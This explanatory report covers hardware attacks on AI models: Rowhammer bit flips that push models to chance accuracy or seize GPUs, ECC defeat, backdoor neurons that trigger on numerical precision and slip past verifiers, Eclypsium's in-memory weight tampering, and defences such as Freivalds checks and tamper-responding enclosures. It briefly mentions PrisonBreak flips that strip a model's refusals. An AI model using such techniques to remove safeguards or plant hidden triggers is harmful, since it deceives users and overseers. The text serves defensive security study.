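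Abumandour and colleagues tested CoarseHammer in three settings. In the ideal case, where every selected bit flipped, the attack reduced each of the ten models to guessing in 81.5–100% of runs. The median successful run took at most 24 flips. They then simulated memory in which only one bit in 100 million can flip. CoarseHammer still succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks that look for particular bits never succeeded.

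Finally, they attacked models on a real server with an Intel processor and two Samsung DDR4 modules. The table gives median accuracy after the attack for six of the ten models.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy from guessing | Flips that hit target numbers (average) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (images) | 95.9% | 11.2% | 13.9 | 10.1% |
| ResNet50 (images) | 96.1% | 11.2% | 10.0 | 13.4% |
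| DenseNet121 (images) | 82.2% | 11.2% | 2.5 | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (language) | 60.4% | 25.0% | 129.7 | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (language) | 62.2% | 25.0% | 128.5 | 25.0% |
| Phi-4-Mini (language) | 63.3% | 25.0% | 129.7 | 25.0% |

Each attack took 24–32 seconds once the attacker had mapped the memory, and fewer than 3% of attempts crashed the victim's program. Each language model took well over a hundred flips, though the ideal-flip tests suggest that far fewer would have been enough. The language models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, and ran from ordinary server memory, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work on a much larger model spread over several GPUs.

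Some existing defences do little against CoarseHammer. Limiting activations to a normal range made no difference, because 8-bit models already do almost the same. Aegis, which takes each answer from a randomly chosen layer, only raised the median number of flips needed against ResNet18 from four to six. Abumandour and colleagues also continued training six image classifiers during the attack. Four of them always fell to chance accuracy, but ResNet50 partly recovered between flips and fell to chance accuracy in only 44% of runs.

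One defence against this attack would be to keep spare copies of the high-precision numbers and compare them. This would take little extra memory, because those numbers make up less than 0.04% of a language model's stored bits. An attacker who knows the weights could still search the rest for bits that do harm when flipped.

All these attacks on language models disable them. The attack in *PrisonBreak* (2025), by Coalson, Woo and colleagues, is instead meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. It needs at most 25 flips, but the attacker has to know the weights. This change would be harder to notice than a collapse in accuracy, because the model would still answer ordinary questions.

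### From eight flips to tens of thousands on a GPU

GPUs run most large models, but until 2025 nobody had shown Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar then produced eight flips in the GDDR6 graphics memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. One of these flips caused the drop from 80% to 0.1% accuracy that Osborne describes, because it hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. Across five image classifiers, Lin and colleagues found accuracy losses of 56–80%.

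The attacker needed only ordinary permission to run programs on the GPU. To damage someone else's model, they would also need to share the GPU with the victim, for example on a cloud service where customers take turns and their data stays in memory between turns. Error-correcting code (ECC) was turned off, and it would have corrected bit flips at this rate.

Three more attacks followed in 2026 before the Toronto group described a much stronger one in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026).

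| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte with ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The best attacks on DDR4 reach about 550,000 flips per gigabyte, so GPU memory no longer looks much safer. The paper's headline increase of up to 23,500 times is misleading because it compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000. When Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on the same cards, the increase was 143 times on the A5000 and 2,602 times on the A6000. The GPU rates per gigabyte are also extrapolations from four of each card's many memory banks, totaling half a gigabyte or less.

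GPUThor flips far more cells than GPUHammer because it spends less time on decoy rows. GPUHammer activates every row equally often, so the row next to the victim's data gets roughly 17,000 activations between refreshes. The weakest cells on these cards flip after 12,300 to 15,800 activations, so only a few flip. GPUThor uses just enough decoys to evade Target Row Refresh and activates the adjacent row up to 110,000 times.

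### Why three flips can defeat error correction

ECC stores extra bits so that valid patterns differ from each other in several places. The simplest code that corrects one flip and detects two stores each bit four times, so only 0000 and 1111 are valid. If the memory returns 0001, the most likely explanation is a single flip from 0000, and the hardware restores 0000. If it returns 0011, both valid patterns are two flips away, so the hardware detects the error but can't correct it. But if three flips turn 0000 into 0111, the hardware treats the result as 1111 with one error, changes the remaining 0 to 1, and returns the wrong value without an alarm.

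Real ECC uses far fewer extra bits. Nvidia doesn't publish its scheme, but Lin and colleagues deduced from their experiments that these cards protect every 16 bytes of data with one extra byte. This scheme has the same weakness, because three flips within a 16-byte block can look like one flip somewhere else, and the hardware then changes a fourth bit.

Several flips rarely fall in the same block unless there are very many of them. If $n$ flips land at random among $N$ blocks, the expected number of pairs that share a block is about

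$$\frac{n^2}{2N}$$

At GDDRHammer's rate of 758 flips per gigabyte, the formula predicts one pair in about 230 gigabytes, which is more memory than any of these cards has. But in the four banks of the A5000, GPUThor caused 94,389 flips among 16.8 million blocks. The formula predicts about 270 pairs there, and Lin and colleagues counted 306, plus two triples. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, ECC went from protecting amply to failing regularly within about a year.

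Those counts come from cards with ECC off. The team could enable ECC only on its own A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards didn't allow it. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an August draft of the paper, which reported 11 detected but uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption from hammering one bank for a day. The final paper covers four banks and reports 94 uncorrectable errors, about one per hour of hammering, and one silent corruption.

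An uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. If a reset takes 20 minutes, as it can on cloud systems, one error an hour would keep the card out of service for more than five hours a day. An attacker could disable a model this way without changing any of its weights.

The attacker can also take over the computer. GPUs keep tables that record which parts of memory each program may use, and flipping bits in these tables can give a program access to everything. Lin and colleagues did this with ECC on, in under two minutes after four days of preparation. One version of their attack used the silent corruption, and another used detected errors. Detection didn't stop the second version because the card lets programs run for about 10 milliseconds after finding an error. Someone with full control of a computer can copy or replace any model on it. But Lin and colleagues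 don't report changing a model's answers while ECC was on. That would require a silent corruption in a weight that matters.

### Nvidia's advice and the memory that nobody has tested

In July 2025, after the GPUHammer attack, Nvidia advised customers to turn on ECC. ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow models by up to 10%. The Next Web, in *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, calls this advice correct for the attacks that existed then.

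OSG (2026), an organisation for shared research computing, summarises the combination of measures that Nvidia recommended in a notice of August 2026. Nvidia advises customers to still turn on ECC, but also to use the computer's IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a GPU can reach. It also advises them to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and choose data-centre products where security matters most. Because the problem is in the memory hardware, a new driver can't fully solve it.

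The IOMMU blocks the version of the takeover that relies on detected errors, but Lin and colleagues' other version worked even with the IOMMU on. That version needs a silent corruption in a suitable place, and they found only one such corruption in four banks. Nvidia's measures therefore make a takeover less likely but still possible, and they don't stop an attacker from repeatedly crashing the card. The simplest protection for a valuable model is not to share its GPU with strangers, though this doesn't help if an intruder can already run programs on the machine.

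These results may not apply to the most powerful AI hardware. GPUThor caused no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards that Lin and colleagues tried, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2, the stacked memory in some data-centre GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, another team found most of 25 GDDR6 cards vulnerable but couldn't compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because researchers may not have found the right pattern yet. For example, researchers had already flipped bits in HBM2 on laboratory test boards.

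Lin and colleagues did not test GDDR7, or the HBM3 and newer HBM3e memory that many recent data-centre GPUs use. These types have additional ECC inside the memory chips. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature turn it on automatically. This ECC corrects isolated flips before the rest of the system can detect them, but other researchers have already caused Rowhammer flips in DDR5, a type of main memory with the same kind of protection.

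## Why can verified software not guarantee a correct result under physical attack?

A proof about software assumes that the machine works as specified, and it doesn't cover whether the input is true. An attacker can make that assumption false by injecting faults, or supply a false input by spoofing a sensor. In either case, the device can give a wrong answer even though the proof is still correct.

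### What a proof covers

Most proofs about software have the same form. If the input $x$ meets some condition $P$, and the machine follows its specification, then the output $y$ meets another condition $Q$:

$$P(x)\ \text{ and the machine follows its specification} \;\Rightarrow\; Q(y)$$

Take a small network that reads handwritten digits. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published it in 2018, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used it to test how far such proofs can be trusted. Its input is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and it has about 166,000 weights. Wong and Kolter trained it so that changing every pixel by up to 0.1 shouldn't change the answer. Suppose the network reads a picture $x^*$ as a "1". A robustness proof for that picture then establishes that

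$$\text{if } |x_i - x^*_i| \le 0.1 \text{ for every pixel } i, \text{ then } f_1(x) \ge f_j(x) \text{ for every digit } j$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the network's score for digit $j$. No amount of testing could establish this, because there are far too many such pictures to try.

A program called a verifier finds the proof by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1 - x_2$, and the two pixels have brightness 0.5 and 0.2. If each can change by 0.1, $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The result lies between $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and $1.2 - 0.1 = 1.1$, so it is positive for every allowed picture. The verifier carries such ranges through all the layers. If the score for "1" is at least as high as every other score throughout the final range, the proof is complete. The ranges often become too wide to show whether this holds, and many verifiers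 then split the problem into smaller cases. A verifier is called sound if everything it proves is true.

### When the picture is false

Suppose a machine uses this network to read numbers from paper forms through a camera. An attacker who shines a bright spot on the paper can change some pixels from 0 to 1, which is ten times the limit in the proof. Raising the limit doesn't help much, because at 0.5 no network could meet the requirement. An attacker could then turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which the network would have to read as every digit at once.

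The proof helps even less if the attacker spoofs the camera so that it outputs a clean picture of a "7" while the paper shows a "1". The network correctly reads the picture as a "7". The input meets the proof's condition, the machine follows its specification, and the output is what the proof guarantees, but the answer is wrong because the proof doesn't cover what is on the paper. Running the verifier on each new picture would only show that the network also reads similar pictures as a "7".

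A designer could assume that the camera's picture matches the paper to within 0.1 per pixel, but a spoofing attacker makes that assumption false, and no proof about the network can make it true again. Similarly, formally verified navigation software on the *MSC Antonia* would have processed the false satellite position without error.

### When the machine breaks its specification

A robustness proof treats the weights as constants, so it applies only to a network with those exact weights. If a flipped sign bit changes the weight 2 in the small example to −2, the neuron on the chip computes $-2x_1 - x_2$. Its result now lies between −1.5 and −0.9, so it is always negative, although the verifier proved it always positive with the original weight.

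A proof can account for some faults. The digit network's weights take up about 5.3 million bits in 32-bit format, so a proof against any single bit flip has to cover 5.3 million altered networks. A proof against any two flips has to cover about 14 trillion. A verifier can check many of these networks together by giving each weight a range of values, but a flip in the top exponent bit stretches that range to around $10^{38}$, which makes the bounds on the network's output too wide to be useful.

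Skipped instructions are easier to handle. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) replaces almost every instruction in a common ARM instruction set with a short sequence, and formally proves that the sequence still gives the right result if the processor skips any one instruction in it. But the proof assumes a single skip and no corrupted values. Only experiments can show whether real attacks meet these assumptions, and the experiments have to be repeated as attack equipment improves.

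### Rounding errors in the deployed network

A proof can also miss the deployed network when nobody disturbs the hardware. Verifiers usually reason about exact arithmetic, while a real chip rounds. A 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant bits, so $2^{24} + 1$ gets rounded back to $2^{24}$. The order of a calculation therefore matters:

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1$$

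With 64-bit numbers, both give 1. GPUs split long sums among many circuits, and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many pictures the network processes at once.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to defeat a verifier's guarantee. They took ordinary trained networks and looked for images that the verifier had certified as safe by a narrow margin. They then found small changes to these images, within the certified limit, that made the real network give a different answer. The guarantee fails only in such near-ties between two answers, where a tiny rounding error can change the result. Szász and colleagues point out that the attack also requires the verifier and the deployed network to use different numerical precision.

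Szász and colleagues produced much larger failures by tampering with the digit network. They added neurons that compute a sum like the one above, and a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers if the sum comes out a certain way. The computer running the network triggers the backdoor, not anything in the picture. The table shows some of the results. PyTorch and Flux are software libraries for neural networks.

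| What the added neurons detect | Where accuracy was 98.11% | Where accuracy was 0.11% |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 64-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers |
| Precision, reversed | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
| Order of additions, first version | PyTorch on a GPU, ten pictures at a time | PyTorch on a GPU, one picture at a time |
| Order of additions, second version | PyTorch on a GPU, one picture at a time | Flux on a GPU, one picture at a time |

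They then tested eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on the altered networks. All ten set-ups caught the first version of the order backdoor, but none reliably caught the precision backdoor or a third, harder version of the order backdoor. That third version didn't activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried, but a sound verifier should still have found it. More exact calculation wouldn't have helped, because the verifier would still be checking the ideal network instead of the deployed one.

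Someone has to plant these neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that an honestly trained network would fail on a new computer. It's a warning to anyone who buys a network from a supplier they don't trust and relies on a proof of its robustness. The gap is easier to close on a device that always adds in the same order with the same precision, because the verifier can then follow the same steps. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which lets designers firmly limit the rounding error. That would suit many small field devices, which already use integers.

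### What cheaper proofs cover

Proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that this work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs are about the compiled code that a processor runs, so a compiler error can't invalidate them.

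EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. The proofs establish that, for any input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't establish that the program's output is correct, and they assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

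Within those limits the proofs are valuable, because memory errors are a common way for remote attackers to take over a computer. But a glitch can cause an error that a proof has ruled out. Suppose a program checks whether its input fits in the space available and stops if it doesn't. A proof can establish that the program never writes past the end of that space. If a glitch makes the processor skip the check, the program will write an input that is too long past the end, even though the proof covers that input. The break-in to Tesla's Autopilot computer worked in a similar way.

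### The file and the copy in memory

Many systems check a model's file before they run it. Nvidia, for example, signs the models it distributes. It lists a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and puts one digital signature on the whole bundle. Nvidia says this lets customers detect unauthorised modifications before deployment. After this check, the computer copies the weights into memory and computes its answers from that copy.

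On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration in which it changed the weights of a model running on an Nvidia computing platform. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) names Nvidia as a partner in the work. In one example, the altered weights raised the model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, a model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026), calls the difference between the checked file and the copy in use an "integrity gap".

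This attack was remote rather than physical. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, explains that the attacker first needs access to either a data processing unit, which handles a server's network traffic and can reach its memory, or the controller that administrators use to manage the server remotely. Certain protections also have to be switched off. Two independent hardware experts whom CNN consulted found the work credible.

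Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*). This fits the demonstration, which depended on weakened protections. But a file check can't detect a later change to the copy in memory, whatever causes it, and access rules don't stop Rowhammer.

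A computer can periodically repeat the hash check on the copy of the weights in memory. This would reveal a flipped bit in a weight, though perhaps only after the model had used that weight for a while. It wouldn't reveal a fault in an activation, because there is no known correct value to compare the activation with.

### Computing the answer twice

Software can also check the computation. The simplest way is to run the network twice and compare the answers, which takes twice the time or twice the hardware. This detects a momentary fault in one run, but not a flipped weight or a spoofed picture, because both runs use the same wrong weight or picture.

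Repetition also works only if faults are unreliable. If a LATCH attacker with a 17.8% success rate per electromagnetic pulse had to succeed in two independent runs, the rate would fall to about 3%. But the voltage glitches in the LATCH tests were so reliable that an attacker who could glitch both runs equally well would get matching wrong answers almost every time. Hommes and colleagues didn't test this two-run attack.

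Random numbers make it harder to produce matching errors. Instead of copying a value $x$ directly, a program can add a random number $r$ and subtract it again:

$$x = (x + r) - r$$

The program does this twice, with different random numbers, and compares the results. Suppose $x$ is 73 and the random numbers are 20 and 51. The first calculation adds 20 to get 93, then subtracts 20 to get back to 73. The second adds 51 to get 124, then subtracts 51 to get back to 73. If a fault replaces both sums with 0, the results are −20 and −51, and the program detects the difference.

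Hommes and colleagues built this into the routine that copies bytes on their laboratory microcontroller. Their version loads the original byte separately for each calculation, then reads the stored result back to check that it is intact. They applied 500 electromagnetic pulses at a moment when such pulses had worked before. The check raised an alarm in 107 trials (21.4%), and no wrong byte got through. The pulse presumably had no effect in most of the other trials, so the result amounts to 107 faults caught out of 107. That is good evidence, although a true miss rate of up to about 3% would also fit it. They tested only the copying routine, not a complete protected network.

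An attacker could defeat the check with two faults. If both loads return 0 instead of 73, the error happens before the program adds the random numbers, so it adds and subtracts them correctly, gets 0 both times and raises no alarm. The attacker could also corrupt one calculation and then disrupt the comparison. Hommes and colleagues managed neither attack because their equipment couldn't produce two strong pulses in such quick succession, but they expect that faster equipment could.

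The same trick works for the multiply-and-add step that makes up most of a network:

$$ab + c = \big((a + r)\,b + c\big) - rb$$

Here, one instruction becomes ten, so the network would run roughly ten times slower, and the program needs twice as many registers. In simulation, Hommes and colleagues found eight pairs of instructions where skipping both would defeat this version of the protection.

### Checking a matrix product cheaply

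In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check multiplications. A layer that processes many inputs at once multiplies two tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose the chip has multiplied $A$ by $B$, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and returned $C$. To check this, the program picks a list $r$ of random zeros and ones and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

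This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications because it only multiplies a matrix by a list, whereas computing $AB$ in the standard way takes $n^3$. For $n = 4{,}096$, that is 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

To see why the test works, let $D = AB - C$ be the error. If $C$ is wrong, at least one entry $d_{ij}$ of $D$ isn't zero. The test misses the error only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero, including

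$$(Dr)_i = d_{ij}\,r_j + (\text{terms that don't contain } r_j)$$

If all the random bits except $r_j$ are chosen first, the terms in brackets have a fixed value, and changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the total by $d_{ij}$. The total can therefore be zero for at most one of the two choices, so a single test misses the error with probability at most ½. After $k$ tests with fresh random lists, the probability of missing it is at most $2^{-k}$. Twenty tests would miss fewer than one error in a million and take about 1.5% of the computation of the original multiplication. This holds for any error the attacker chooses, as long as they can't predict $r$.

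The test saves no work when a layer processes a single input, because multiplying a matrix by one list takes no more work than the test itself. In *Slalom* (2019), Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh solved this by doing part of the work in advance. The program multiplies a secret random list $r$ by the weights $W$ once and stores the result, $s = r^\top W$. Whenever the chip computes $y = Wx$, the program only has to check that $r^\top y = s\,x$. If $s$ comes from the correct weights, this version can also detect weights flipped afterwards. Freivalds' original test can't do that, because it uses the same wrong weights on both sides.

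Rounding causes problems for both versions. The two sides of the test add their numbers in different orders, so floating-point sums rarely match exactly even if nothing is wrong. The program has to accept small differences, so it misses faults of that size. Most would be harmless, but the backdoor neurons in Szász and colleagues' networks respond to differences as small as a rounding error. Networks with 8-bit weights and activations avoid the problem because their sums are whole numbers and should match exactly. The program has to check these sums before converting them back to 8 bits.

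Freivalds' test also covers only the matrix products. These make up most of a network's computation, but the softmax glitch happened outside them. Software has to check the rest in other ways, for example by running it twice, which adds little computation because the rest is so small.

### Checks that run on the same chip

Each of these methods ends with the processor comparing two numbers and jumping to an alarm routine if they differ. If the check runs on the chip under attack, the attacker can corrupt the answer with one fault and make the processor skip the jump with another. Checking the comparison as well only adds another instruction for the attacker to skip.

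Extra checks make an attack harder because the attacker needs several well-timed faults in a row, but they are less of an obstacle than designers once hoped. In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (2023), Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi attacked four commercial microcontrollers, two of which had built-in protection against glitches, and injected four coordinated voltage faults in about a day on average. This is practical with a stolen device on a bench, but hardly practical against a moving car.

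A separate chip with its own power supply and clock is a better place for the check, because a glitch on one chip then does not affect the other. But the second chip has to receive the data and be able to stop the machine, so the attacker may attack the wires between the two chips instead.

### Can a proof include the hardware?

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro think proofs should extend to the physical device. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they propose that powerful AI systems run only on hardware that accepts a program only with a proof that it meets requirements set by people. AI would write the programs and find the proofs. Nobody would have to trust that AI, because a short, simple program can check even a proof that was hard to find. To deal with physical attacks, they want the hardware to detect tampering and respond, for example by erasing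 its cryptographic keys.

A proof about the digit reader would then only need to assume that the machine either follows its specification or stops working, rather than that it always follows its specification. For example, if the weights are encrypted and opening the case destroys the key, an attacker who opens it is left with a device that can't read digits.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson disputes that proofs can give strong guarantees of this kind. He argues that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as well as the model that connects the two. Many of the dangers people most want to rule out involve systems such as the human body, which nobody can model precisely enough. A proof about a physical system also depends on the system's starting state, which someone has to measure. Anyone can check a proof about a program on their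 own computer, but to know that it applies to a particular machine, someone has to inspect that machine, and inspect it again later because it may have changed.

Rowhammer supports Dickson's argument. Before researchers described it in 2014, a designer proving that programs can't alter each other's memory would naturally have assumed that reading one row of memory leaves the others unchanged. Even if the proof had no errors, Rowhammer could still have flipped bits in those other rows. Claude's library proofs strengthen the opposing argument that AI can make proofs easier to produce, but they don't check the model of the processor, which they assume is correct.

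A guarantee is harder to support when it has to cover more of the world. A sealed case is relatively simple, and engineers can test whether drilling into it breaks a sensing wire. They can therefore gather strong evidence for a narrow claim, such as that nobody can drill through this case without destroying the key. That claim doesn't cover electromagnetic pulses, which can affect a chip through its closed package. The claim that a car will brake for a pedestrian is much broader. A laser aimed at the car's lidar from the roadside can hide the pedestrian without touching the case, so a tamper sensor inside the case would not detect the attack.

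## How does tamper-resistant hardware detect and respond to an intruder?

Tamper-resistant hardware surrounds a chip with a barrier and sensors, and the most secure versions erase their secrets as soon as a sensor reading is abnormal. This makes drilling and probing difficult. It has failed when attackers disabled the tamper alarm, and it does not protect against false signals from outside the barrier.

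### Resisting, showing and responding

Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to open. For example, a manufacturer may cover a circuit board in hard resin, so that removing the resin is likely to tear off components. Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone opened it, as a broken seal does. Tamper-responding hardware reacts to being opened, usually by erasing its secrets.

A seal is useful on a server that an inspector visits every month, but not on a captured drone, where only the attacker will see that the seal is broken. A drone carrying a secret model therefore has to destroy the model's decryption key before the attacker can read it.

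### Inside a tamper-responding module

An early example is the IBM 4758, a circuit card that banks used from the late 1990s to protect cryptographic keys. A mesh of fine conductors, held in place by resin, surrounded the electronics. A battery kept a monitoring circuit running even when the card was out of the computer.

The circuit detects a drill by measuring the mesh's electrical resistance. As a simplified example, suppose a 3-volt battery sends a small current through a fixed resistor of 10,000 ohms and then through the mesh, whose resistance $R$ is also 10,000 ohms. The voltage across the mesh is

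$$V = 3 \times \frac{R}{R + 10{,}000}$$

which gives 1.5 volts. If a drill cuts the conductor, the current stops and $V$ rises to 3 volts. A more careful attacker first connects a wire across part of the mesh, then drills through the part that no longer matters. Bypassing a tenth of the mesh this way lowers $V$ to 1.42 volts, so the alarm has to react to a change of less than a tenth of a volt.

Temperature can cause an equally large change. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so if the mesh warms by 30 degrees, $V$ rises to almost 1.59 volts. The designer can avoid this by replacing the fixed resistor with a second stretch of mesh. Both stretches then warm together, and $V$ stays at 1.5 volts.

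Other sensors cover attacks that leave the mesh intact. A voltage sensor detects glitches and a disconnected supply. A light sensor detects when someone opens the case, which is normally dark inside. A temperature sensor is necessary because very cold memory can keep its contents for a while without power, which would give an attacker time to read them after the device tries to erase them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends several sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable the alarm at a single point.

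The response has to be fast, and overwriting many gigabytes of weights would take too long. The module therefore stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps only a short key, perhaps 256 bits, in a small battery-powered memory. When an alarm goes off, the module overwrites that memory or cuts its power. The encrypted weights remain, but nobody can read them without the key.

### Early failures

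In *Tamper Resistance* (1996), Anderson and Kuhn warned against trusting tamper-resistant hardware. They reported that attackers routinely broke smartcards and that even a chip a government agency had called "the most secure processor generally available" was vulnerable. In the accompanying talk, summarised in USENIX's *Tamper Resistance*, Kuhn divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. A device that stops a hobbyist may still fail against a company with a chip-testing laboratory.

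In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758 without damaging its mesh. They sent the card's banking software a sequence of permitted commands that made it export its keys in a form they could break. The enclosure worked as designed, but its sensors monitored only the card's physical state.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Buyers often rely on FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for hardware and software that protects cryptographic keys. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) sets out the standard and refers to an international standard for the detailed requirements. FIPS 140-3 has four levels, each adding to the one below.

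| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or similar features that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase secrets when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection and response on all sides, and active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage |

The consultancy Corsec's guide *FIPS 140-3* says tamper detection and response start at level 3. But a level 3 module may have a simple switch under its lid, which doesn't detect a drill coming through the side. According to Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, only level 4 is meant for places where nobody can guarantee physical security. A lamp post with a camera on it is one such place. Utimaco sells level 4 modules, but its description fits the requirements.

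A certificate shows that a module passed defined tests, but not how much time or money a break-in would take or whether the module resists attacks invented later. The testing company atsec (2019) explains that manufacturers of modules below level 4 can list protections against attacks that have no testable requirements. Public documents don't help much either. One manufacturer's documentation mentions little more than a hard metal case, a removable cover and a switch that erases secrets.

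Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale in 2025 with the highest rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of them, but thought it unclear whether the devices would withstand state-backed attackers.

### Enclosures that generate the key

A mesh that needs constant power stops working when its battery runs out. Researchers have therefore built enclosures that generate a key from their own physical variations instead of storing one. This kind of key source is called a physically unclonable function, or PUF.

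The enclosure contains many pairs of electrodes. Small manufacturing differences give each pair a slightly different capacitance (ability to store charge). When the device starts, it measures these differences and turns them into a key that decrypts its other secrets. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that drilling damages electrodes and destroys the key, even if the device is off. It also describes the main difficulty, which is responding to an attack while tolerating ordinary changes in the surroundings.

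Error correction lets the device tolerate a limited number of changed bits. Suppose the measurements produce 100 bits, heat and ageing change up to 5 of them, and the device can correct 10, so it generates the right key in normal use. If a drill hole changes 30 bits, correction fails and the device can't decrypt anything. But a very thin needle might change only 4 bits, and lowering the limit to catch it would leave less room for heat and ageing.

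Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker might also read the key from the chip's wiring or registers while the device is using it. Generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to catch a fast attack on a running device, so they suggest adding active sensors.

### Radio waves inside a server

Wrapping a mesh around a whole server, which needs openings for air and cables, is expensive. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) tests an alternative that works with the existing metal case. One antenna inside the case transmits radio waves, and another receives them after they bounce off the walls and components. A metal needle inserted into the case changes these reflections. The system compares each measurement with a stored reference and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

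The researchers used a robot to insert needles into an idealised enclosure and a running 19-inch server. In the enclosure, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. In the server, where fans and temperature changes also affect the radio waves, it reliably detected needles 1 millimetre thick at a depth of 40 millimetres over ten days. However, ten days is short compared with years of service, and 40 millimetres may be deep enough to reach a component near the wall.

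An attacker could also try to manipulate the radio signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) studies a surface that uses software to change how it reflects the signal. The correct measurement then depends on the surface's current setting, which makes it harder to fake, just as a changing pattern makes a lidar pulse harder to imitate.

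### Glitch detectors on the chip

Many devices in the field have no special enclosure. AMD's *Physical Security* leaves coatings and enclosures to the company that builds the finished product. The chip may still have its own sensors for the glitches that make it skip instructions or corrupt numbers.

One common sensor detects a stopped clock by sending the clock signal through a chain of delay elements. While the clock runs, its alternating highs and lows travel along the chain, so some elements output 1 and others 0. If the clock stops, all the outputs soon become equal, and a simple circuit raises an alarm. Similar chains can detect a drop in voltage, because signals travel more slowly at a lower voltage.

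Tamper-resistant hardware must respond to an attack as well as detect it. On Microchip's PolarFire chips, the hardware reports a clock fault to the rest of the chip, but the product's designer decides what happens next. Other chips have less protection. Microchip's *PSIRT-151* (2026) warns that voltage glitches can bypass the startup protections of its SAMA5D4 processor, and advises customers to prevent access to the processor's power supply, which only the product's case can do.

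### Chypnosis

An alarm on the chip is useful only if the chip is still running to carry out the response. Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Chypnosis* by lowering the supply voltage so quickly that the chip stopped before it could erase anything.

The attack works because memory cells need less voltage to keep a bit than logic circuits need to change one. If $V_{\text{keep}}$ is the lowest voltage at which memory keeps its contents and $V_{\text{switch}}$ the lowest at which logic works, the attacker holds the chip at a voltage $V$ where

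$$V_{\text{keep}} < V < V_{\text{switch}}$$

The clock then stops, but the data stay in memory. Even if a sensor has already detected the drop, the circuit that overwrites the key needs another clock tick to act. An ordinary glitch lasts only an instant before the chip carries on, but here the voltage stays low, so the attacker can take as long as necessary to read the data.

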